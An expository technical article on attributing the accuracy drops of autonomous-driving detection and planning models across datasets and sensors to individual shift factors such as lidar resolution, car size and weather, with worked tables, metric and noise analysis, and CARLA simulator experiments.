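# Attributing cross-domain failures of driving models to individual shift factors

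## What it means to attribute a performance drop to a factor

A driving model is a program trained on recorded or simulated drives to do part of the driving, such as finding other road users, predicting where they will go or choosing a path. These models usually perform worse in conditions that differ from those in their training data. The training conditions are called the source domain, and the test conditions are called the target domain. A shift factor is one nameable difference between the two, such as the lidar (a laser scanner), the size of the cars or the time of day. Attributing a performance drop to shift factors means working out how much of the drop comes from each one.

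In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained PointRCNN, which uses lidar measurements to draw a 3D box around each car, on KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe. For nearby, unobstructed cars, it scored 82.5 out of 100 on held-out KITTI scenes and 11.9 on scenes that the robotaxi company Waymo recorded in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. The total drop (source score minus target score) is 70.6 points. PointRCNN trained on Waymo's data scored 85.3 on the American scenes, so they were not unusually hard. The transfer loss, which compares the two detectors on those scenes, is 73.4 points.

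Nearly everything differs between KITTI and Waymo. KITTI was recorded with a single 64-beam lidar in clear weather by day, while Waymo combined five lidars and also recorded in rain and at night. The average labelled car is 4.80 m long and 2.11 m wide in Waymo, against 3.89 m and 1.62 m in KITTI. Waymo also counts every kind of vehicle as a car, whereas KITTI labels trucks separately, so a detector that correctly ignores a truck under KITTI's rules is marked as missing a car on Waymo. An engineer who knows only the 11.9 figure cannot tell whether to buy another lidar, collect American data or adjust the boxes.

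### Models, sensors and scores

Engineers have traditionally built driving systems as a chain of models. A perception model turns sensor data into a list of objects and their positions, a trajectory prediction model forecasts where those objects will be in the next few seconds, and a planning model picks the car's path. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, survey the newer end-to-end models, which learn the whole mapping from sensors to path or controls, often through internal stages similar to the old ones. They warn that perception modules may optimise detection scores that are only weakly related to planning. The most damaging factor can therefore depend on which stage's output is scored.

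The main sensors are cameras and lidar. A camera gives a detailed image but doesn't measure distance directly. A lidar times the return of laser pulses to produce a cloud of 3D points, and its number of beams (or "lines") sets how finely it samples the scene vertically. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that a detector optimised for one sensor layout often degrades severely on another. It also reports that different layouts produce different point clouds even within one region, so performance can drop without a change of city.

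Detectors are scored using intersection over union (IoU), which divides the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total volume they occupy together, so 1 is a perfect match. Wang, Chen and colleagues count a car as found only if the IoU exceeds 0.7, a threshold strict enough that an error in size alone can cause a miss. If a predicted box has the average KITTI dimensions and lies wholly inside a true box with the average Waymo dimensions, the IoU is about 0.53, and the car counts as missed even though the detector put the box in the right place.

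A detector also gives each box a confidence score. Accepting boxes with lower scores finds more of the true cars (higher recall) but usually adds more false ones (lower precision). Average precision (AP) is precision averaged over the range of recall. *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 recall levels. Mean AP (mAP) averages AP over object classes such as cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The scores in the German-American case are AP for cars in 3D. In bird's-eye view, which ignores height errors, the same KITTI detector scores 45.2 on Waymo instead of 11.9.

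Planners need other tests. In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path, which the evaluator compares with the human driver's path. Two common measures are average displacement error, the mean distance between the two paths, and final displacement error, the distance between their endpoints. The proposed path doesn't affect what the model receives next, because the next frame also comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model's decisions determine what it receives next, usually in a simulator with traffic that reacts. The score depends on how much of the route the car completes and what it hits. *DriveE2E* (2025) combines the two approaches by simulating sensor data for the model's car while the other vehicles follow their recorded tracks without reacting.

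Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give different results. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven methods and found a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and closed-loop driving score, which is indistinguishable from no correlation with so few methods. The correlation was 0.90 across eight methods for a newer open-loop score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which penalises collisions and leaving the road and gives credit for progress. The remaining gap is probably because small deviations that are harmless in a single open-loop prediction compound in closed loop. A shift factor that barely changes the displacement error could therefore still make closed-loop driving much worse.

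### Why two datasets cannot name the cause

Public datasets differ in several factors at once. Eskandar and colleagues labeled each of their six source-target pairs with the gaps they considered mainly responsible for the performance drop, choosing from location, sensor resolution and weather. They labeled two pairs, Waymo to nuScenes and nuScenes to KITTI, with both location and resolution (nuScenes was recorded in Boston and Singapore with a 32-line lidar). They labeled Waymo to KITTI with location alone, because both main lidars have 64 lines, but that label leaves out other differences. The lidar's vertical field of view runs from −17.6 to 2.4 degrees in Waymo and from −23.6 to 3.2 degrees in KITTI. Weather may differ too, since Eskandar and colleagues list Waymo's weather as clear, while Wang, Chen and colleagues list rain and night driving.

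Differences in labelling rules make attribution harder still, because they leave no trace in the sensor data. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025) points out that the nuImages class "police vehicle" includes objects that Cityscapes would label as car or motorcycle. Adding more datasets to the comparison is of limited help, because each has its own city, sensors and labelling rules.

Even perfect measurements may not reveal which factor caused a performance drop. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, give an example in which a model predicts Y as a fixed multiple φ of X. Either Y arises first and X is a noisy copy of it, or the reverse. In both cases, shifting the mean of the variable that arises first from μ₁ to μ₂ changes the model's average squared error by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²). The change should be attributed to whichever variable arose first, but the error is the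 same either way, so the investigator has to know how the data came about or control that process.

A similar problem arises in the German-American comparison. Waymo's labeled boxes could be larger because the cars are larger, or because annotators drew looser boxes around the same cars. Wang, Chen and colleagues checked that most boxes fit tightly around the laser points inside them, and concluded that the cars themselves differ. This check gave them information about the data that they could not have gotten from the AP.

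Holding all else equal means changing one factor while keeping the trained model, the scoring rule and every other property of the scenes fixed. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, come close to this in VISTA, a simulator that turns real recordings into scenes for closed-loop driving. They describe each environment by five factors (rural or urban scene, season, weather, time of day, and the type of other road users) and build test conditions that differ from the training condition in one, two or three of them. Every model drives the same routes with the same random seeds for 100 episodes per condition.

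### The drop as a function of what changed

Let N be the set of all shift factors on the investigator's list and S any subset of N. D(S) is the model's score in the source domain minus its score when the factors in S take their target values and all the others keep their source values. This follows Zhang and colleagues, who define the value of a set of shifts as the change in performance when only that set shifts. D of the empty set is zero, and D(N) is the total drop if the list is complete. If the list omits a factor, a remainder of the drop is not attributed to any factor. D(S) can also be zero or negative, since some shifts don't affect a given model's score and some improve it.

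Three quantities follow:

- The change-one effect of factor i is D({i}): everything as in the source except i.
- The restore-one effect of i is D(N) − D(N without i): everything as in the target, and then i goes back to its source value.
- The interaction of i and j is D({i,j}) − D({i}) − D({j}), the part of a joint drop that the separate drops do not account for.

The change-one and restore-one effects measure different things. For example, suppose a detector scores 80 in its source domain, and the target domain has a coarser lidar, rain and larger cars.

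| Factors changed | Score | D(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80 | 0 |
| lidar | 60 | 20 |
| rain | 62 | 18 |
| cars | 65 | 15 |
| lidar, rain | 56 | 24 |
| lidar, cars | 45 | 35 |
| rain, cars | 47 | 33 |
| all three | 41 | 39 |

The lidar has the largest change-one effect (20 points), followed by rain (18) and the cars (15). The restore-one effects are 39 − 33 = 6 for the lidar, 39 − 35 = 4 for rain and 39 − 24 = 15 for the cars, so the cars move from last place to first by a wide margin. The coarser lidar and the rain both thin out the points on distant cars, so a detector that already misses those cars because of one has few left to miss because of the other, and their interaction is −14. Fixing only the lidar, despite its largest change-one effect, would recover 6 points. The change-one effects sum to 53 and the restore-one effects to 25, so neither set adds up to the total drop of 39.

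The reversal can occur only with at least three factors. With two, each factor's restore-one effect equals its change-one effect plus their interaction, so both effects shift by the same amount and keep their order, though their sizes and even their signs can change. In Mallak and Maalouf's tests, one policy (a model that outputs steering and throttle directly) trained on rural summer days had a success rate of 100% in those conditions, 60.6% in urban scenes, 92.1% at night and 84.8% in urban scenes at night. The change-one effects are 39.4 points for urban scenes and 7.9 for night, but the joint drop is only 15.2, so the interaction is −32.1. Restoring daylight in urban scenes lowers the success rate from 84.8% to 60.6%, so the restore-one effect of night is −24.2. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that urban lighting at night brings out useful edges. That may be right, but VISTA works from real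 recordings, so the urban day and night tests may use different streets.

The same issue arises in other fields, such as climate modelling. *Multi-variate factorisation of numerical simulations* (Lunt, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of the warm Pliocene, about three million years ago. A modeller can switch carbon dioxide to its Pliocene level first and the ice sheets second, or the other way round. Both orders account for all of the warming and are equally valid, but they generally attribute different shares of it to carbon dioxide. Averaging a factor's share over every order gives its Shapley value, which is one way to settle on a single number.

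### Test data, training data or outputs

An investigator can change a factor in the test data, the training data or the model's outputs, and this choice determines which practical question they can answer.

Changing the test data keeps the model fixed, as D(S) requires. Eskandar and colleagues thinned KITTI's scans from 64 lines to 32 and 16, leaving the streets, cars and labels untouched, and ran detectors trained on the full scans. PV-RCNN, one of the nine detectors they compared, scored 77.6 AP on cars at 32 lines and 54.1 at 16. A company can use a change-one test like theirs to measure how much accuracy it would lose at home with a cheaper lidar. To decide whether to buy a matching sensor for a new city, the company needs the restore-one effect, which is measured on target scenes as the old lidar would have recorded them.

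Changing the training data helps decide whether to collect or convert data. By training their KITTI detector further on only ten labelled Waymo scenes, Wang, Chen and colleagues raised its score from 11.9 to 70.9. This is a strong argument for collecting a little local data, but it is almost no use for attribution, because the ten American scenes change the lidar, cars, streets and labelling rules all at once. A training intervention can isolate a factor only if it changes that factor alone. Wang, Chen and colleagues did this when they resized the cars in the German scenes, and the experiment helped support their conclusion that car size is the main cause of the drop. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) do the equivalent for cameras by re-rendering whole datasets to match another vehicle's camera setup, which reduces the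 need for new recordings. However, retraining produces a different model, so the points it recovers are not values of D(S) and do not belong in the same sum.

Changing the model's outputs takes the least effort and tests whether a correction after the fact would be enough. The detector SECOND predicts each box by adjusting an anchor, a template of fixed size. Eskandar and colleagues took a version trained on Waymo and raised its AP on KITTI cars from 16.4 to 66.8 by changing only the anchor size at test time, without retraining. They tuned the anchor on labelled target data, so the result shows what a correction could achieve when such labels are available. It is less informative about the cause of the drop. The best anchors were always smaller than the one used in training, even where the target's cars were larger on average, so the new anchor was not simply correcting for the difference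 in car size.

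## Measuring the drop before dividing it

An attribution divides a performance drop among shift factors, but the size of that drop depends partly on the investigator's choices. These include the reference model, the metric for scoring the bounding boxes or the driving, and the number of scenes and training runs used for each score. These choices can move tens of points from one explanation to another before the investigator changes any shift factor.

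### The reference model

The German-American comparison comes from a larger experiment. Wang and colleagues converted KITTI, Waymo, nuScenes, Argoverse (recorded in Miami and Pittsburgh) and Lyft (Palo Alto) to KITTI's format, trained a detector on each and tested it on all five. They did this with PointRCNN and again with PIXOR, which sorts the laser points into a grid and detects cars in a top-down view. Both detectors are old, so their scores don't show how well current systems perform. But the results cover all 25 pairs of training and test datasets, so a reader can compare every transferred detector with one trained on the target.

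That comparison splits the total drop in two. Write A(s,t) for the score of a detector trained on s and tested on t. Then

A(s,s) − A(s,t) = [A(s,s) − A(t,t)] + [A(t,t) − A(s,t)].

The left side is the total drop and the last bracket is the transfer loss. The middle bracket compares the two detectors, each on its home dataset. It is positive when the target is harder even for a detector trained there, so it can be called the difficulty term. For PointRCNN on nearby, unobstructed cars, at an IoU threshold of 0.7, the split looks like this:

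| Source → target | AP | Source-trained, at home | Source-trained, on target | Target-trained, on target | Total drop | Difficulty term | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI → nuScenes | 3D | 82.5 | 13.3 | 38.1 | 69.2 | 44.4 | 24.8 |
| | bird's-eye | 88.0 | 47.4 | 73.4 | 40.6 | 14.6 | 26.0 |
| KITTI → Waymo | 3D | 82.5 | 11.9 | 85.3 | 70.6 | −2.8 | 73.4 |
| | bird's-eye | 88.0 | 45.2 | 90.1 | 42.8 | −2.1 | 44.9 |
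| nuScenes → Lyft | 3D | 38.1 | 38.2 | 87.3 | −0.1 | −49.2 | 49.1 |
| | bird's-eye | 73.4 | 89.0 | 90.2 | −15.6 | −16.8 | 1.2 |

The KITTI detector's total drop in 3D accuracy is about the same on nuScenes and Waymo, but only on Waymo is the whole drop transfer loss. A detector trained on nuScenes scores only 38.1 on nuScenes, so 44.4 of the 69.2 points lost there reflect a harder target and 24.8 are transfer loss. Wang and colleagues suspect that the sparse 32-beam lidar makes nuScenes harder. If they are right, adapting the KITTI detector to nuScenes might recover about 25 points, and recovering the rest would require a better sensor.

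The total drop can also be zero even when there is a problem. The detector trained on nuScenes scores the same on Lyft as on nuScenes, but a detector trained on Lyft scores 49 points higher on Lyft.

All of this treats the target-trained detector's score as the best that the target allows, which is a strong assumption. KITTI supplied 3,712 training scenes and the other datasets between 11,040 and 13,122 each, so some of the KITTI detector's transfer loss may come from having less to learn from. The target-trained detector has also learned the target's labelling rules, and any difference in those rules counts as transfer loss even if every car is equally easy to see. Nor is its score always a ceiling. On nuScenes cars 30 to 50 m away, the detector trained on nuScenes gets a 3D AP of 4.1, while those trained on Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo all get 9.1. (That figure is one eleventh of 100, so it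 probably reflects a few good detections at the lowest of eleven recall levels and not much skill.)

Preprocessing can also change the split. When Wang and colleagues resampled the laser points before passing them to PIXOR, the nuScenes-trained model's bird's-eye-view score on nuScenes rose from 56.8 to 66.2, while the KITTI-trained model's score fell from 39.4 to 35.7. The total drop from KITTI to nuScenes grew only from 47.8 to 50.2 points, but the transfer loss grew from 17.4 to 30.5, even though the cities, cars and lidars were unchanged.

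Some recent papers call the reference model an oracle. *CCF* (2026) tests camera-lidar detectors on nuScenes scenes recorded in rain, at night and in Boston, and uses oracles trained on the standard nuScenes training split. These oracles were trained on the target conditions but also on more data overall, so their lead over the source-trained model reflects both advantages.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a drop, without needing a target-trained model, into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different relation between inputs and correct answers. It separates them by comparing the model's errors on a shared distribution of inputs that occur in both domains. This suits its example of predicting employment in West Virginia and Maryland, because similar people live in both states. Lidar datasets may have very few inputs in common. Wang and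 colleagues trained a classifier to guess which dataset a car's laser points came from, and it was almost always right.

Whichever reference the investigator picks, target data must not be used to train or select the source-trained model. *GBlobs* (2025), a study of cross-dataset lidar detection, takes the last checkpoint (saved state) of training and does no tuning. Choosing the checkpoint that scored best on the target would shrink the measured transfer loss and leave less of it to attribute to shift factors.

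### The metric

At an IoU threshold of 0.7, a detector can fail on a car by not detecting it or by drawing an inaccurate box around it. Lowering the threshold reduces only the second kind of failure. With KITTI as the target, Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold step by step. Every detector's score rose and then levelled off below about 0.4, where the detectors trained on other datasets performed on a par with the one trained on KITTI. Most of the failures were therefore cars that had been detected but given misplaced or mis-sized boxes.

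The sweep shows that the measured drop depends heavily on the threshold. The KITTI-sized box inside a Waymo car counts as a miss at 0.7 but would pass at 0.4. An investigator who had started with the looser threshold would have found hardly any transfer loss on KITTI and would never have suspected car size. The sweep does not distinguish errors in size from errors in position or heading, so Wang and colleagues then corrected the box sizes alone.

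The choice between bird's-eye-view and 3D metrics matters just as much. From KITTI to nuScenes, the transfer loss is about the same under both, but the difficulty term is 44.4 points in 3D and 14.6 in bird's-eye view. Most of the drop therefore comes from the harder target in 3D but from poor transfer in bird's-eye view.

For the nuScenes detector on Lyft, the transfer loss is 49.1 points in 3D and 1.2 in bird's-eye view. Since the bird's-eye view ignores height, the loss must come mainly from boxes with the wrong height or vertical position. A box with a perfect footprint around a car 1.71 m tall, the Lyft average, falls below 0.7 overlap if it sits just over 30 cm too high. Differences in car height can hardly explain the loss, because nuScenes cars average 1.73 m. The detector has the same weakness on nuScenes, where its 3D score is 35.3 points below its bird's-eye score. Much of the transfer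 loss therefore looks like a fault that the detector acquired in training, perhaps from the sparse scans, and that would appear on any dataset.

The difficulty term and the transfer loss also depend on which cars count as easy. KITTI counts a car as easy if it is at least 40 pixels tall in the image, but other datasets have sharper or more zoomed-in cameras, so more distant cars also qualify. Under this rule, 38.3% of the nuScenes validation cars are easy, compared with 18.4% under the 30 m limit that Wang and colleagues used instead. With the pixel rule, the KITTI-trained detector scores 82.3 on KITTI and 7.1 on nuScenes, while the nuScenes-trained detector scores 21.3 on nuScenes. The difficulty term grows to 61.0 points and the transfer loss shrinks to 14.2.

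Two papers criticise overlap (IoU) as a measure of transfer. *CornerPoint3D* (2025) points out that two predictions can overlap the true box equally and get the same AP, although only one is accurate on the sides nearest the lidar. Those are the sides the car might hit, and the sensor usually sees them best, so the paper proposes two additional cross-domain metrics that focus on them. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) drops IoU because it is unstable when only a few laser points hit an object. It instead accepts a prediction if its centre lies within a set distance of the true one (0.5, 1, 2 or 4 m), and it also reports counts of hits, misses and false alarms at one fixed confidence level. Centre distance suits sparse scans, but it does not penalise a box that is in the right place but the wrong size, so a study of car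 size that used only this measure would find almost no effect.

Driving scores have similar blind spots. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tested agents in CARLA, a driving simulator, and compared their usual driving score with their decision accuracy, which measures whether they stop or continue when they should. BridgeDrive ranked fourth by driving score, with 71.8, yet its decision accuracy of 0.26 was worse than every other driving agent's. TF++ ranked last by driving score, with 59.5, but its decision accuracy was nearly twice as high as BridgeDrive's, at 0.49. If a shift factor made an agent stop less readily at obstacles, its driving score might not reflect the change.

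Before changing any factor, it is safest to compute the drop under two or three metrics that tolerate different errors. If the drop differs between metrics, that difference already narrows down the cause, as it does for nuScenes and Lyft.

### Noise in the test

Suppose a simulated car completes 60 of 100 episodes. If the episodes are independent, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. A change-one effect is the difference between two such rates, so its standard error is about 7 points. An interaction combines four rates, so its standard error is about 10 points, and the interaction must be nearly 20 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The interaction of −32 points between urban scenes and night in Mallak and Maalouf's tests is large enough. Halving these standard errors takes four times as many episodes.

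Frames from one drive are not independent, because they show the same street and often the same cars. A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per drive and ρ the correlation between them. With 4,000 frames from 20 drives and a correlation of 0.1, the test gives about as much information as 190 independent frames. Resampling whole drives instead of single frames gives a more realistic error bar.

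Even a large number of checks may provide little evidence of a difference between models. *MOVER* (2026), a paper on a driving planner, reports 29 collisions for one version of its model and 18 for another in 15,357 checks. The second count is more than a third lower, but a test that treats the collisions as independent gives a p-value of 0.14. The evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests, because one predicted path can collide at several time horizons and consecutive observations share a scene.

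Clustering also affects simulator routes. Khanzada and Kwon (2026), in *Dreaming Across Towns*, trained driving agents in two CARLA towns and tested them in two others, with fixed weather and no other traffic. They trained each method with five random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), chose checkpoints using only the training towns, and drove 60 episodes per test town. They treated the seed, not the episode, as the unit of analysis. Their best method succeeded in 36.6% of episodes in one test town (95% interval 30.5 to 42.7) and 85.6% in the other (84.0 to 87.2).

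The second interval is suspiciously narrow. It implies that the five success rates had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, whereas sampling 60 independent episodes at that success rate would alone produce one of about 4.5 points. The likely reason is that all the episodes in a town use the same six routes. Khanzada and Kwon state that the intervals cover the randomness of training under a fixed test. The intervals therefore leave out variation from the choice of routes and cannot be used to estimate how the agents would do on other streets in the same town.

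### Noise in the training

Retraining a model with another seed gives a different model. This doesn't matter when explaining why one particular detector fails, because D(S) concerns a fixed model. But transfer loss always compares two separately trained models, so it includes training noise. This noise also affects any claim about a dataset or a method.

This noise can be larger in the target domain than in the source. *Rethinking Cross-Sensor Domain Adaptation for Bridge Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports results from three training seeds for models that label laser points on bridges rather than roads. The three models scored 62.98, 62.63 and 62.20 in the source domain, and 53.35, 53.14 and 50.00 respectively on the target sensor. The standard deviation is 0.39 points in the source and 1.88 in the target, and the total drop ranges from 9.5 to 12.2 points depending on the seed.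 The drop can therefore vary between seeds even when the source scores agree closely. Whether driving detectors behave the same way is an open question, but it is easy to check.

The size of the problem varies a great deal:

- *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) repeated one configuration in the MetaDrive simulator, and the rate of catastrophic failures moved by 7 to 8 percentage points. On the easiest level, individual seeds ranged from 8% to 50%.
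- *Foundation Model Priors Enhance Object Focus in Feature Space* (2025) trained a camera detector three times for the move from clear to foggy street scenes and got 46.9, 46.7 and 47.4 mAP. It notes that earlier work in its field largely reports single runs.
- *NCGR* (2026) tested a single trained camera detector under four random draws of camera misalignment, and its mAP stayed between 25.4 and 25.9.
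- *CLOVER* (2026) found a difference of less than 0.02 points between three training seeds on NAVSIM, whose evaluation is deterministic. That makes the score repeatable, but another sample of scenes could still give a different one.

Wang and colleagues report one value per cell in their cross-dataset table. Noise of this size can't explain a transfer loss of 73.4 points, but a gap of two or three points between cells is too small to interpret.

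### Paired tests and many comparisons

Driving the same routes under both conditions removes much of the noise, because each route's difficulty cancels out. Suppose a policy completes 60 of 100 routes by day and 50 at night. Treated as two separate samples, the 10-point drop has a standard error of 7 points and could easily be chance. But if 12 routes went from success to failure and 2 from failure to success, the paired standard error is 3.6 points, and an exact test on those 14 routes gives a p-value of about 0.01. Studies that publish only the two averages leave out the per-route results this analysis needs.

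Pairing works only to the extent that runs are repeatable. *Beyond Infraction Scores* reports that CARLA can produce different outcomes even with the same traffic seed, so a single run is one sample of the possible outcomes. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) addresses this by training each configuration with three seeds and evaluating each model nine times.

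Matching training seeds may only slightly reduce the noise when comparing two models. In *EviScope*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a camera-radar detector for trucks seven times with a small added module and seven times without it, using the same seven seeds. The module changed mAP by −0.27 on average, with a standard error of 0.22. The differences between matched runs therefore had a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with about 0.64 for unmatched runs if both versions vary as much as the one without the module. Matching probably helps so little because their training is not fully deterministic, so two runs with the same seed still differ.

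The same experiment shows the risk of looking for gains in many places. An average over two seeds had shown a gain of 1.5 points in the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size and motion. Over all seven pairs, the gain was 0.31 with a standard error of 0.36. Lyu and colleagues had also seen a gain of about 5 points on a subset of the data. They fixed a criterion for a promising gain at long range and tested it on the remaining pairs, but the gain did not meet it.

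An attribution study is prone to this kind of error because it tests many factors. Five factors and their ten pairs make 15 tests. If the tests were independent and no factor or pair had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be 54%. Holm's correction, which Mallak and Maalouf apply to their paired tests, addresses this by ranking the p-values. With 15 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/15, the next below 0.05/14, and so on. The first p-value that misses its threshold, and every larger one, is treated as not significant.

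Error bars are useful only if readers know what they represent. Under the reporting checklist in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), authors should state the source of variation, such as the initial weights or the choice of test data, and whether they give a standard deviation or a standard error. With three runs, the choice of formula also makes a noticeable difference. The foggy-street study reports a standard deviation of 0.29, which comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by three, while the usual sample estimate divides by two and gives 0.36. According to *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), many formal methods for splitting a drop produce no confidence intervals, which matters most when labelled data from one of the domains are scarce.

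## Changing one factor at a time in a simulator

In a simulator, an investigator can change the lidar while keeping the car, the streets and the day the same, which is rarely possible on a real road. They control every condition and can drive through the same scene as often as they like. Many such experiments use CARLA, which offers ready-made towns and lets the user set the sensors, weather and traffic. These experiments isolate the effect of changing one factor, but it is less certain that the effects would have the same size, or even the same ranking, with real sensors.

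### The procedure

1. Fix the map, routes, traffic, weather, vehicle, sensors and random seeds. This configuration is the source.
2. Choose one setting, such as the number of lidar channels (beams), and list the values it will take.
3. Generate training and test data for each value, with everything else the same.
4. Test the source-trained model at every value.
5. If the budget allows, train a model at every value too, and test each model at every value.

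Step 4 fills one row of a train-by-test table, in which each row is a trained model and each column is a test condition. That row is enough to calculate the model's change-one effects. Mallak and Maalouf's tests of five environment factors in VISTA give such effects, and Embacher and colleagues built their CamShift dataset to allow similar comparisons for cameras.

Step 5 fills the other rows. Within a column, the gap between the diagonal cell and any other cell is a transfer loss. Differences between diagonal cells show what a company would gain or lose by switching sensors and retraining.

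Fixing the seeds does not guarantee identical scenes. In a closed-loop test, other drivers may react to the car, so the traffic diverges as soon as the car behaves differently. For a perception model, it is safer to mount every version of the sensor on one simulated car and record from all of them at once. In *OLISTER*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University, Yücedağ (2025) did this in CARLA with lidars of 16, 32, 64 and 128 channels, all in the same position.

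Yücedağ had to hold constant some conditions that are easy to overlook. One was the recording rate. The detector merges successive scans and uses the time between them, so a different rate would have been a separate shift factor. Another was the presence of laser points on the recording car's own body. A detector that never saw such points in training kept reporting false objects around the car, so Yücedağ removed the points from every scan.

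### Four lidars in one position

Yücedağ collected 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds in a single CARLA town, with random traffic, which gave 27,902 labelled samples per lidar. On each of the four datasets, Yücedağ trained CenterPoint, a detector that sorts laser points into vertical columns and looks for the centres of objects from above. Training took 11 hours for the 16-channel lidar and 33 hours for the 128-channel one, on four graphics processors. The mAP scores cover cars, pedestrians and motorcycles:

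| Trained on | Tested on 16 channels | 32 channels | 64 channels | 128 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 channels | 84.0 | 82.7 | 77.6 | 66.8 |
| 32 channels | 77.1 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 93.4 |
| 64 channels | 66.2 | 90.9 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| 128 channels | 55.4 | 85.5 | 94.9 | 97.2 |

Along the diagonal, each doubling of the channels, with retraining, adds less than the one before. Going from 16 to 32 adds 10.1 points, the next doubling adds 2.3 and the last adds 0.9. Part of this flattening could be a ceiling effect, since scores this close to 100 have little room to rise, but returns diminish even after allowing for that. The remaining error (100 minus the score) shrinks by 63%, then 39%, then 23%.

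The rows show an asymmetry. The 64-channel model loses 30.2 points when the lidar drops to 16 channels, while the 16-channel model loses only 6.4 when the lidar gains channels up to 64. It would be easy to conclude that adding channels is nearly harmless. Splitting each total drop into a difficulty term and a transfer loss gives a different picture:

| Trained on → tested on | Total drop | Difficulty term | Transfer loss |
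|---|---|---|---|
| 64 → 16 channels | 30.2 | 12.4 | 17.8 |
| 16 → 64 channels | 6.4 | −12.4 | 18.8 |
| 128 → 32 channels | 11.7 | 3.2 | 8.6 |
| 32 → 128 channels | 0.7 | −3.2 | 3.8 |

Between 16 and 64 channels, the transfer loss is about the same in both directions. The total drop in accuracy is larger when moving to sparser scans because they contain less information, so even a detector trained on them does worse. When moving to denser scans, the extra information offsets most of the transfer loss. A company that upgraded its cars from 16 to 64 channels without retraining would see accuracy fall by only 6 points, so it might overlook the nearly 19 points it could gain by retraining. Between 32 and 128 channels, the asymmetry remains after the split, since the transfer loss is more than twice as large when channels are removed as when they are added.

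Yücedağ suspects that the 16-channel model has memorised the point patterns of its sparse scans. The per-class scores fit this idea. When that model is tested on 128 channels, AP falls by only 5.4 points for cars but by 15.1 for pedestrians and 31.4 for motorcycles. Unlike smaller objects, a car keeps a recognisable shape at almost any point density.

The thesis's general statement that resolution disproportionately affects smaller objects holds for some changes of lidar but not others. When the 128-channel model is tested on 16 channels, its score falls by 49.9 points for cars, 43.4 for pedestrians and 42.0 for motorcycles. When the 32-channel model is tested on 16 channels, its score falls most for pedestrians (28.1 points), followed by cars (14.4) and motorcycles (12.0).

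For a fleet with mixed lidars, Yücedağ suggests training on 32 or 64 channels, and the table supports this. Averaged over the four test lidars, the 32-channel model scores 89.8, the 64-channel model 87.7, the 128-channel model 83.3 and the 16-channel model 77.8. The top two are close and each cell contains a single score, so another training run could reverse their order.

The table also shows why a single number can't describe the effect of lidar resolution. Yücedağ tries to estimate one by taking each model's scores on 32 and 128 channels, subtracting the higher from the lower, and fitting a bell curve to the differences. For cars, the average is a 10.1-point loss, but it comes from only three models. The 32-channel model loses almost nothing, the 64-channel model loses 10.8 points, and the 128-channel model loses 19.6. The average is close only to the 64-channel model's loss, and the subtraction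 hides which lidar gave the lower score.

Yücedağ repeats this with other metrics and recommends the nuScenes detection score as the most robust because it varies least. Only half of that score is mAP, and it may vary less simply because it responds less to a shift. From 128 to 16 channels, the score falls by 24.0 points while mAP falls by 41.8. A metric that responds less makes different shifts harder to tell apart.

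### The settings that changed with the lidar

Even this design changed more than the lidar. CenterPoint's columns are 0.2 m wide, and the standard configuration keeps at most 30,000 of them during training and 40,000 during testing. These limits suit a 32-channel lidar, but scans from 64 or 128 channels can exceed them, and the detector then discards data at random. Yücedağ estimates that this affected about 30% of the columns containing objects in the denser datasets.

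Going from 32 to 128 channels therefore changed both the scan and the share of it that reached the detector. Some of the saturation may come from the change in that share. If so, an engineer who attributed the diagonal results to the lidars alone would underestimate the more expensive sensor. Yücedağ warns that the saturation depends on the model and its settings, and proposes raising both limits to 100,000, halving the column width and adding layers to the detector. The thesis does not report results with these changes.

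Making all three changes at once would improve the detector but would not explain the saturation. To test whether the limits caused it, an investigator would raise only the limits, to a value the densest scan never reaches, and retrain all four models. If the diagonal still flattened after 32 channels, the limits would not be the reason. Tuning the settings separately for each lidar would answer the buyer's question of how well the best available detector works with each sensor, but the detector would then change along with the lidar.

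The labels could be another hidden factor. CARLA reports every object in the scene, even those the sensor can't see, so the thesis's conversion tool can delete labels for objects with too few laser points on them. If it counted the points separately for each lidar, the 128-channel test set would include distant objects that the 16-channel set leaves out. The table's columns would then differ in which objects the detector has to find as well as in its input. Using the same list of objects for all four lidars would prevent this, although the sparser lidars would never hit some of the objects on it.

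### Weather, time of day and town

A drive can't be both rainy and dry, so recording everything at once doesn't work for weather. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022), a large CARLA dataset, instead averages over many drives. It has 4,250 sequences, each recorded under fixed conditions from a random starting state, with the combinations of weather, time of day and traffic density spread evenly over them. Each condition therefore has its own streets and cars, and the averages are comparable only because there are so many drives.

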